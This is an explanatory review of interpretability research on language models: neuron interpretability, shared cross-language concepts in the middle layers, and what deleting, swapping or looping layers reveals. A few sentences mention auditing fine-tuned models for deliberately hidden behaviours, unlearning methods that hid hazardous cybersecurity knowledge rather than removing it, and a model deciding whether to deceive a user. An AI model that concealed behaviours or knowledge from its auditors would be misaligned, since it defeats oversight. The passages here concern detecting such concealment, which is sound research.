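The function $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ acts as a gate. It is close to zero when $z$ is well below zero and close to $z$ when $z$ is well above it. If $g \cdot x$ is 3 and $u \cdot x$ is −2, then $a$ is about −5.7 and the neuron subtracts a multiple of $w$ from the stream. The same neuron can therefore have different effects when $a$ is positive and when it is negative, and Cammarata calls these two sides its poles.

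In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and 7% have two related jobs, with 2% to 4% not yet understood. An earlier project he started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023. The two figures come from different models, tools and criteria, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the neurons. Cammarata warns that the new estimate depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations to include. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

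### Goodfire's tests on a larger scale

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence in the essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. They asked how many neurons matter at once, how many functions each neuron has, and whether a short description of a neuron can predict what it does.

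To answer the first question, they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every pass, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme values, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

A neuron could still fire rarely but for many unrelated reasons. Tigges and colleagues therefore traced which earlier neurons drove each strong activation and which later ones it affected. They grouped activations with similar circuits into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the others. One neuron fired mainly for Colorado but had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This classification depends less on whether two texts seem similar to a person, a weakness of earlier ratings.

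For the third question, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the judge estimated the neuron's activation token by token in passages where it fired strongly. The researchers removed the neuron from the model and inserted these estimates in its place, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing it. The second result is more convincing because a description such as "Colorado" would do well in the first test even if the neuron also responded to Utah. But it covers only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

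### What neurons add, and how they store facts

Later in November, two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its Fellows programme, published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpreted each neuron by its output, the vector it adds to the stream, which they translated into tokens with the Jacobian lens. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both in a text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics look unrelated from the inputs alone, and an automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John.

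In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is consistent with the finding that neurons fire in unrelated contexts, because it concerns what a neuron adds each time it fires. The analysis may also miss functions that no token expresses, such as marking a position in the text.

Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This is compatible with the representational drift that Belrose and colleagues measured, because the activations as a whole can drift while many individual directions keep their meanings. Belrose and colleagues also found that a translator for one layer works almost as well on neighbouring layers.

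They then switched off neurons to see how Llama recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, which is consistent with the redundant routes that Hochman and colleagues found. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but can still be interpreted. If so, a person could work out what the model uses to recall a fact, but probably couldn't delete the fact by removing one neuron.

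*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* compares neurons with trained tools. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons without labelled examples, using the neurons' descriptions, the passages that activated them most and the tokens they promote. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. Their output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had hidden in fine-tuned models.

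The same study tested "unlearning" methods meant to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most appeared to hide it instead. When labels are available, neurons have the same weakness as autoencoder features, but using them requires no second network and avoids the information lost when an autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations.

### Objections to the neuron studies

The essay got a lot of attention. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire. Other researchers were less enthusiastic, according to *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but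 didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that the field can explain under 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models.

The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tests the sparsity result on more models. It measures how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the increase in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed per token still rose, because the larger models have many more neurons.

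| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Goodfire's 7.8% figure also looks less impressive under this analysis, because its test left untouched an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough. By Bushnaq's argument, even a 2.9% rise in loss may correspond to a substantial amount of training.

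Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look selective partly because the router has already sorted the text, so each expert receives only some of the tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Goodfire studied a different model, whose router depends less on which token it receives.

Interpretability also varies with the model and with the method of describing neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a small transformer that allows only a few neurons to be active at a time with an ordinary one that predicts text equally well. GPT-4o-mini described neurons from the passages that activated them most, then classified new examples as active or silent. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, a 43% relative improvement that implies about 61% for the ordinary model,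 where guessing would give 50%. Goodfire's agents could run experiments on each neuron and would probably have described them better, but the result is a reason not to assume that all neurons are as clear as those in Qwen.

Neurons also do not make learned features redundant. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP's computation with sparse features. Many of their features were copies of single neurons. The rest varied with the random seed, which suggests that they are partly products of the method. But they also represented many interpretable concepts that no single neuron did.

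Even a correct description of every neuron wouldn't explain a complex behaviour on its own. A person who knows what each of 286,000 neurons does on a token still has to work out how they combine. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata considers the importance of such combinations an open question. Circuits with about 100 neurons exist for narrow tasks such as verb agreement, but deciding whether to deceive a user or planning a long program may involve far more neurons.

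In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but notes that the field set out to explain, and even anticipate, unexpected behaviour in new situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activations on ordinary text may fail on the unusual prompts where such behaviour appears. Testing it on those prompts would show whether it captures what the neuron computes or only the contexts in which it usually fires.

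## 2024–2025: whether the middle layers share concepts across languages

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the bridge in several languages and in photographs. This suggests that a model may use the same representation of a concept across all languages. But a model could also translate its input into English, the language of most of its training text, and then process the translation. In 2024, researchers began to test these possibilities by applying the logit lens to prompts with no English.

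### English words on the way to Chinese

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) studied Meta's Llama-2 models. The models' training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese, though the Chinese text still came to 2.6 billion tokens.

Their translation prompts listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", and stopped where the Chinese word for flower, 花, should begin. Their cloze prompts gave a Chinese sentence with a word missing, such as one about something that grows in gardens and that people often give as a gift. The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. They could then compare the lens's probabilities for "flower" and 花 at the last position of each prompt, at every layer.

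In all three model sizes, neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle and then declined, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it near the end.

To see how much of each vector the lens can detect, Wendler and colleagues also measured what they called token energy:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_t\,\cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{mean}_{s,t}\,\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

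Here $u_t$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $t$. A vector at right angles to every row has an energy of 0, and a vector as close to the rows as they are to each other has an energy of 1. The table shows how the 80-layer model translated into Chinese.

| Layers | Depth | Entropy of the lens's guess | Token energy | Leading language | Proposed stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 1–50% | About 14 bits | About 20% | None | Input space |
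| 41–70 | 51–88% | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English | Concept space |
| 71–80 | 89–100% | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese | Output space |

An entropy of 14 bits is close to what equal probabilities for all 32,000 tokens would give. Wendler and colleagues proposed that the model first joins pieces of words and builds a better representation of the input, then works with abstract concepts, and finally turns a concept into a word in the target language.

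### Translation or shared concepts

The English words have two possible explanations. Llama-2 may translate "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into 花, or its middle layers may represent the concept of a flower independently of any language, in a vector that happens to lie closer to the row for "flower" than to the row for 花. Wendler and colleagues favoured the second explanation and described the model's common language as concepts biased towards English.

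For example, suppose the residual stream has three coordinates. The first represents the concept of a flower, the second represents language (negative for English, positive for Chinese) and the third represents context. The row of $W_U$ for "flower" is (2, −1, 0) and the row for 花 is (1, 2, 0). If we ignore normalisation and all other tokens, the lens gives these probabilities:

| State | Vector | "flower" | 花 |
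|---|---|---|---|
| Concept without a language | (2, 0, 5) | 88% | 12% |
| Concept with Chinese selected | (2, 2, 5) | 2% | 98% |

The first vector's language coordinate is zero, but the lens still shows the English word "flower" because that word's row has the larger concept component. Training mostly on English text could produce such rows. The lens can't detect the third coordinate.

The low token energy in layers 41 to 70 fits this account, since most of the vector there has little effect on the logits. But it doesn't rule out translation, because the small remaining part could still represent an English word while the rest represents the context.

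### Patching the language and the concept

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to test whether a model can change the concept without changing the language. They ran the 32-layer Llama 2 7B on two prompts, one translating "book" from German to Italian and the other translating "lemon" from French to Chinese. They then copied the vector at the last position of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

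Patching any of layers 0 to 11 left the model's answer as "lemon" in Chinese. Patching a layer from 12 to about 16 changed the answer to "limone", Italian for "lemon", and patching a later layer changed it to "libro", Italian for "book". In this task, the last position therefore receives the output language at about 38% of the model's depth and the concept at about 50%.

Dumas and colleagues tried to get "book" in Chinese by patching the position of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer through the last. This worked when the patch began anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15. But the model might have a separate procedure for each language pair, with a different representation of "book" for each. To test this, they averaged the vectors for "book" from prompts in five different language pairs. If those vectors were specific to a language, the average should be unusable, but it raised the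 probability of the correct Chinese word. Averaging over several prompts in the same language pair did not. They found the same improvement in five other models, including Aya 23 8B, which its developers trained specifically to be multilingual.

This is good evidence that the languages share a representation, at least for simple nouns. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't translate into English internally. None of the prompts used English, but if the model internally turned the German, Dutch and Russian words for "book" into the same English word, their average would work just as well.

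Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested the role of English more directly. They looked for passages that the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B translates well between one pair of languages but badly between another pair. They copied the vector at the last position of a successful run into a failing run. As a control, they copied in a vector from a successful run on a different passage.

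When the successful run was a translation into English, patching at layer 16 usually made the failing run answer in English too. A vector from an unrelated passage worked equally well, so the useful information at that layer was about the language, not the passage. The content began to matter at layer 17. On multiple-choice questions about a text, patching in the vector for the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while a vector from another question left accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing. The choice of a particular non-English language settled only around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order of stages in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

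An English signal that appears before the content can't be a translation of it. It looks more like a default output language that later layers override. But this argument applies only to the last position, and the model could have translated the words at earlier positions.

Studies also differ on whether the language or the content is fixed first. Dumas and colleagues found that Italian was fixed before the concept, whereas in Gemma a specific non-English language was fixed after the content. They also mention parallel work on factual questions that found the opposite order to theirs.

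### English in ordinary sentences

Single-word translation is an unusual task, so Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each word, they checked whether its English equivalent appeared in the logit lens at an earlier layer. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but the English equivalents of "du" and "le" did not. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first across the models, but grammatical words rarely did in Llama and Aya.

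An English equivalent appeared for 71% of the words in Mandarin sentences in Gemma-2-27B, which was trained mainly on English, and for 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages.

Schut and colleagues then steered the models towards topics such as animals. They computed steering vectors from sentences in each language, and the English vectors generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. They argued that in a universal space, vectors from every language should work about equally well. They concluded that models make key decisions in a space closest to English.

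The steering result shows that English has an advantage, but it doesn't show that the model translates, because a model trained on far more English may form more accurate vectors from English sentences. The advantage also depends on the task. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) steered Llama-3 towards positive or negative text in Spanish and Chinese, and English vectors worked about as well as vectors from the language of the text.

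Schut and colleagues' own experiment on facts fits better with the idea that languages share concepts inside the model. They took the vectors for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and Dutch, and mixed them in varying proportions. The models mostly remained as accurate as before, and only the language of the answer changed.

### Arithmetic, code, images and sound

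The semantic hub hypothesis extends the idea of a shared space from languages to other types of input. Under this hypothesis, inputs with similar meanings have similar vectors in the middle layers, whatever their type, and researchers can partly interpret these vectors through the model's dominant language. The name comes from a neuroscience theory in which one brain region combines what separate regions process for vision, hearing and other senses.

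If $x$ and $x'$ mean the same thing in two different forms, and $y$ is an unrelated input in the same form as $x'$, the hypothesis predicts that

$$\text{sim}(h(x), h(x')) > \text{sim}(h(x), h(y))$$

where sim is cosine similarity. Wu and colleagues confirmed this for Chinese and English sentences, images and captions, and sounds and labels. In arithmetic, "5+3" was closer to "two plus six" than to expressions with a different value, although the two have no symbols in common.

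The logit lens also gave English words for inputs that were not English prose. After a comma in a Python list, Llama-2's middle layers favoured "and", as if the list were part of a sentence. When the image model LLaVA processed plain coloured images, the token closest to a vector in the model was the colour's name just over 20% of the time at best. The English phase was weaker in arithmetic, where English number words and numerals had similar probabilities until about layer 25, after which the numerals dominated.

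Wu and colleagues used English words to change how models handled these inputs:

| Input | Change to the vectors | Intended result | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4=1+" | Add the difference between "two" and "three" | "2+1" instead of "3" | Over 90% |
| A call to Python's `range` with only an end point | Add the difference between "start" and "end" | The model adds a starting value of 0 | 67% |
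| An image with two colours | Replace the vectors for one colour using the name of a third | The model names the new colour and the unchanged one | Over 80% |

In a fourth test, they shifted the vectors for an animal's sound towards the name of another animal. This changed how likely the model was to say that the animal was a mammal.

The arithmetic result is especially convincing because the model wrote "2" and then corrected the sum with "+1", rather than just repeating the word the researchers had added. But the rates are for the best strengths or layers tried, and they show only that English vectors can influence the computation, not that the model normally relies on English words. A link with English is also less surprising for images and sound, since developers commonly build models that handle them on top of a text model.

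### Models trained on less English

If English is only the nearest label for a shared concept, the label should change with the training data, and Wu and colleagues found that it did. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, the lens favoured Chinese in the middle layers even when the input was English. In BLOOM, which has a more balanced mix, no language clearly dominated, and the top tokens were often meaningless symbols. Yet translations of the same sentence had similar vectors in BLOOM's middle layers, so a model can have a shared space even when the lens doesn't decode it into any one language.

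*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) reports that on Japanese tasks, Llama's middle layers gave high probability to English words, while those of Swallow, which received extra training in Japanese, also gave Japanese words a noticeable probability. In LLM-jp, which was trained on both English and Japanese, English was almost absent from these layers when the model repeated Japanese words or filled in missing ones.

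Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, repeated Wendler and colleagues' translation test on newer multilingual models. English competed less strongly with the target language in Aya-23-8B than in Llama-2-7B, and less still in Apertus-8B, where the target language's probability rose in earlier layers.

The clearest evidence that sharing doesn't depend on English comes from models trained to test this. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models on five languages, with the share of English ranging from 20% to 90%. They trained another without English, on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They then extracted sparse features with transcoders, which Anthropic researchers had also used to trace how a model finds antonyms in several languages.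 They used entropy to measure how evenly each feature's activity was spread across the languages.

In every 12-layer model, features were most multilingual in the middle layers and more specific to one language in the early and late layers. In the model without English, the peak was at layers 5 and 6. Models with only four layers had no such peak, so a shared middle region may require a deeper model. Harrasse and colleagues accept that a model trained mostly on English may still align its shared space with English.

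Shared representations also needn't be neutral between languages. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared small models trained on English alone with models that also learned a second language. The second language changed how English concepts were arranged relative to one another, and the change was larger than the variation between English-only training runs. On average, the effect was largest in the middle layers. The study used only one training run for each language pair and didn't test whether the changes affect what the models write.

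### Why a lens may exaggerate the role of English

A lens turns every vector into a ranking of tokens. No token stands for the concept of a flower, so even a vector that represents this concept independently of language will appear as a word in some language. The vocabulary makes that word more likely to be English. Only 13% of the Russian words and 43% of the German words that Wendler and colleagues tested were single tokens in Llama-2. The lens can show "flower" as a whole word, but only the first fragment of most Russian words. The English phase was less pronounced when the target language had its own single-token words, at least when the task was to repeat a word.

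Bayazit and colleagues compared the logit lens with the tuned lens and a third method on the same activations. The third method estimated the typical distribution of activations for text in each language and checked which distribution a new activation fitted best. The logit lens gave the most weight to English, while the other two favoured the language of the task. In two models, the decoding method and the distribution method seldom identified the same leading language at any point in training.

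Neither alternative is a neutral standard. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the model's final output, which would hide any use of English in the middle layers. The distribution method may detect the script or topic of the input instead of the language of the computation. Bayazit and colleagues say they can't determine from their results which method, if any, is right.

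The text used to fit a lens can also determine the language of its output. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one version of the Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same activations. For a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English version gave "London" and the Chinese version gave the city's Chinese name. In Ministral-3-8B, the two versions had different top tokens for 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two versions fitted on different texts in the same language differed on only 1% to 10%.

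The logit lens isn't fitted to text, so this problem doesn't affect it, but its matrix $W_U$ comes from the same English-heavy training as the rest of the model. He and colleagues also split the rows of $W_U$ into sparse features, much as a sparse autoencoder splits activations. When the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on the top token in Ministral, the same feature contributed most to both tokens' scores in about 60% of cases. In those cases, the two lenses were largely decoding the same information in the activation into different languages.

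## 2024–2026: deleting, swapping and repeating layers

The shared concepts from the last section are most visible in the middle layers, yet deleting one of these layers often has little effect. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, a model still runs if a layer is deleted, swapped with another or repeated. Starting in 2024, researchers made these changes to trained models and used the results to propose stages of computation that most language models share.

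### Removing a layer or changing the order

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. In eight of them, they deleted every layer in turn and swapped every pair of neighbours. If $F_\ell(h)$ is everything that layer $\ell$ adds to the stream, two neighbouring layers normally compute

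$$h' = h + F_\ell(h), \qquad h'' = h' + F_{\ell+1}(h')$$

Deleting layer $\ell$ leaves $h'' = h + F_{\ell+1}(h)$. In a swap, layer $\ell+1$ runs first and layer $\ell$ works on the result:

$$h' = h + F_{\ell+1}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + F_\ell(h')$$

The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token after a layer was deleted or swapped, with no retraining. That range can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruined every model's predictions, spreading the probability over a great many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar harm in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

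Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one, so some of their operations can probably happen in either order. Lad and colleagues think of the first layer as an extension of the embedding, because it puts each token into the form that all the other layers take as input. This fits the abrupt change that nostalgebraist saw after GPT-2's first layer.

### Why a layer can matter even if the model survives without it

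Suppose that "bank" starts 2 logits behind "water", its only rival, and that two layers each add 3 logits in its favour.

| Layers running | Lead of "bank" | Probability of "bank" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 98% |
| Either one | 1 | 73% |
| Neither | −2 | 12% |

Deleting either layer leaves "bank" as the top token. Counting unchanged top tokens would therefore make both layers look dispensable, although the model gets the answer only because of them. This count would also miss the drop from 98% to 73%.

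Components can also change their behaviour to make up for the loss of others, as the backup heads did in the name-completion circuit. Lad and colleagues suggest that residual connections encourage this redundancy because they let many short routes through the model work in parallel.

A layer that matters little on average over ordinary text can still be important for a particular task. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, cite a pruning study by Gromov and colleagues in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but caused maths performance to collapse. According to Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, models can best do without layers in the later part of the middle. They also cite *Transformer Layers as Painters*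 (2024) for the finding that middle layers are more resilient than those at either end.

The damage from deleting a layer is also hard to interpret. Deletion can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, and that alone may make them fail. The damage also depends on what replaces the deleted output. Lad and colleagues replaced it with zero, whereas Belrose and colleagues had proposed using the layer's average output.

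### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined these results with several other measurements and proposed that models work in four stages: detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. They call this a hypothesis in the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025).

In detokenization, the early layers join pieces of words and names into larger units. Attention in these layers goes mainly to the few tokens just before the current one and becomes less local with depth. Lad and colleagues also compared inputs that ended in a four-token word, such as "refurbishments", with inputs that didn't. They found a head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B that moves information from a word's earlier pieces to its last piece.

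The main new evidence for feature engineering comes from probes that judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". The probes' accuracy rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle and then falls. Even the best probes scored only around 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

At these depths, the logit lens still spreads its probability over many tokens. Lad and colleagues conclude that the model has built features it hasn't yet turned into a prediction. But the lens would show the same spread if the model already had a prediction and stored it in coordinates that $W_U$ doesn't fit. Belrose and colleagues had shown that this mismatch is a real problem.

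Around the midpoint, the lens's predictions start to narrow and approach the final output. Lad and colleagues call this stage prediction ensembling, because many neurons seem to jointly promote the answer. To find these neurons, they multiplied the vector that each neuron adds to the stream, $w$, by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$. They count a neuron as a prediction neuron if $W_U w$ has a few large positive entries and little else, and as a suppression neuron if the few large entries are negative. In all 16 models, prediction neurons begin to appear around the midpoint and become more common in later layers.

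In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons and the MLP outputs get larger. This is the residual sharpening stage, in which the model is thought to remove leftover features and rule out unlikely tokens. However, these neuron labels are based only on weights. Output weights alone can't show whether a SwiGLU neuron, the kind used in Llama and Qwen, promotes or suppresses a group of tokens, because it can do either depending on the input.

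Lad and colleagues add that the boundaries are approximate, one layer may take part in several stages, and individual tokens may follow their own paths.

### How much the second half contributes

Csordás and colleagues asked whether deeper models build longer chains of computation or just take smaller steps. They mostly studied the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions.

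The layers' updates shrink sharply relative to the length of the stream around the middle of the model, and grow again only in the last few layers. Through much of the first half, updates tend to point against what is already in the stream, as if erasing it, but from the middle onwards they tend to reinforce it.

To see which layers depend on one another, Csordás and colleagues skipped layer $s$ and measured how much this changed what a later layer $\ell$ adds:

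$$\frac{\lVert F_\ell(h_\ell) - F_\ell(\bar{h}_\ell) \rVert}{\lVert F_\ell(h_\ell) \rVert}$$

Here $\bar{h}_\ell$ is the stream in the run without layer $s$. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed what later layers added, but it affected the output about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The second-half layers therefore seem to adjust the current prediction largely independently of one another.

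The researchers then skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. The architecture partly explains this. In an 80-layer model, later tokens can use layer 70's output only in layers 71 to 80, so a result computed late has little chance to be useful to other tokens.

Csordás and colleagues found no shift towards later layers as maths problems got harder or multi-hop questions required more steps. Such a shift would be expected if models solved problems step by step through their layers. In an arithmetic example on Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the activation at each number with an average one. Every number mattered until about the middle of the model, including those needed only in a later step.

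Their conclusion that the models show no sign of composing intermediate results is stronger than the evidence allows. Biran and colleagues found that bridge entities become readable before the answers to two-hop questions, and a measure that averages over whole layers could easily miss a few heads passing on a result. A finer test by Csordás and colleagues, which subtracts one layer's output from the input of another, found isolated pairs of layers that depend strongly on each other, as the two layers of an induction circuit would.

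Csordás and colleagues also compared a shallow Qwen model with a deeper one. They trained linear maps to predict one model's activations from the other's, and the maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth. The deeper model therefore seems to spread a similar computation over more layers. The extra layers still have some value, because among 132 base models, deeper ones scored better on benchmarks even after the researchers controlled for other aspects of size.

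### Running layers more than once

Lad and colleagues also took blocks of five layers and ran each layer twice in a row, so that 5-6-7 became 5-5-6-6-7-7. In the second half of the model, this made the final prediction more confident, which they take as a sign of extra sharpening. Repeating layers at about 80% to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. Sharpening alone wouldn't change which token ranks first, so the second pass probably changed the ranking as well.

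Some developers now build repetition into their models. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examined four models trained to run a block of layers several times. These models finish the block before starting it again, as in layers 5-6-7-5-6-7.

In three of the four models, the activations settle into a cycle. They approach a state $X$ that one pass through the block, $S$, leaves unchanged, so $S(X) = X$. The state after each layer in the block and the attention patterns then repeat from one pass to the next, although the state after layer 5 can be quite different from the state after layer 6. The activations of the fourth model, Ouro, keep drifting, but its attention patterns stay similar for at least the first eight loops.

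Whether a model settles depends partly on whether it adds the original input $e$ again on every loop. For some of the models, the update is roughly

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e$$

Two starting states converge under this rule if every eigenvalue of $A$ has magnitude below 1. In a looped version of Llama, the largest is 0.48, so after enough loops, each further loop roughly halves any difference between the states. Without the repeated input, $A$ is the identity, and the linear part of the update never shrinks a difference.

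The stages often repeat as well. Over a single loop, Ouro's attention spreads and narrows much as attention does over the full depth of an ordinary Llama model. The looped Llama, built from an existing model, has separate layers before and after the loop that carry out the first and last stages, and the loop repeats the middle ones. A layer's role therefore can't depend simply on how many layers have run before it.

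Huginn, the exception, does not resemble any of the ordinary models that Blayney and colleagues compared it with. They attribute this to its design, which normalises the residual stream at every layer and so prevents any single vector from becoming extremely long.

### Massive activations and compression

In most ordinary models, one vector becomes far longer than those at other positions, sometimes thousands of times as long. It is usually at the first position, where software places a marker for the beginning of the text. Researchers call its largest entries massive activations, and they look much the same whatever the text is about. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they emerge abruptly within one layer and then keep a stable direction.

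Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, argue that massive activations explain two oddities of the middle layers. One is the attention sink, where many heads put much of their attention on the first token even though that token means nothing. The other is the dip in entropy that Skean and colleagues found when they measured how widely a text's token vectors spread.

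The link to entropy is a matter of geometry. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest singular value of the matrix of token vectors, $\sigma_1$, satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. To see why, note that $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest total that the squared projections of all the vectors onto one direction can reach. Projecting onto the first token's own direction already gives $M + \alpha R$. If $M$ is far larger than $R$, this direction accounts for nearly all of the total and the entropy has to be close to zero.

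For example, 100 token vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other, have an entropy of $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits. If the first vector grows to length 100, the entropy falls to about 0.14 bits.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the long vector, the drop in entropy and the attention sinks appear at the same depth in six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. Across layers, changes in the vector's length correlated with changes in entropy at −0.9. Its length correlated less strongly, at 0.58, with the share of heads that had a sink.

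They then intervened on LLaMA3 8B, where the long vector appears in the first layer. When they removed the output of that layer's MLP at the first token only, the vector was at most twice as long as the others. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the sinks disappeared. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the vector grows in more than one step, and they had to block every step to remove the compression completely.

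In models like LLaMA3 8B, deleting the first layer would also remove the sinks, which may be one reason the deletion does so much damage. It can't be the only reason, because the first layer is just as critical in Pythia 410M, where the long vector appears at layer 5.

From these results, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues developed a theory with three phases:

| Depth | Phase | What they propose |
|---|---|---|
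| 0–20% | Mixing | Attention spreads widely and gathers context |
| 20–85% | Compression | Sinks largely stop information moving between tokens |
| 85–100% | Refinement | Vector lengths even out and attention becomes local and selective |

A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend somewhere. The first token can act as a sink that stops information from moving, because its value vector is close to zero and attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

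The experiments are strong evidence that massive activations cause both effects, but the theory goes beyond what they show. In the example with 100 tokens, the other 99 vectors don't change. A drop in this kind of entropy is therefore not evidence that the model has discarded redundant information about the text. The looped models support this point. They show no consistent compression, yet Blayney and colleagues still found a similar pattern across depth in how well probes could answer multiple-choice questions from the models' activations.

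The middle layers must still move some information between positions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count a head as having a sink if it gives the first token an average of at least 30% of its attention, so a head with a sink can still give up to 70% to other tokens. Earlier experiments on factual recall and name completion found heads copying essential information between positions in layers well past the middle. Blayney and colleagues note that attention can spread widely in the middle layers of Llama-type models.

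### Testing the stages in 2026

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked at tasks that might depend more on the middle layers, since these layers tolerate deletion well on ordinary text. They gave models sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same ABBA pattern but share no words. Using sequences from one vocabulary, they trained a probe to identify the pattern from what each layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on sequences from the other vocabulary.

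The probe transferred to new words best in the middle layers. It could not have done so if it had learned only the vocabulary. At similar depths, it also became harder to recover which word the model was processing. Together, these results suggest that the middle layers represent a rule in a form the model could reuse with new words.

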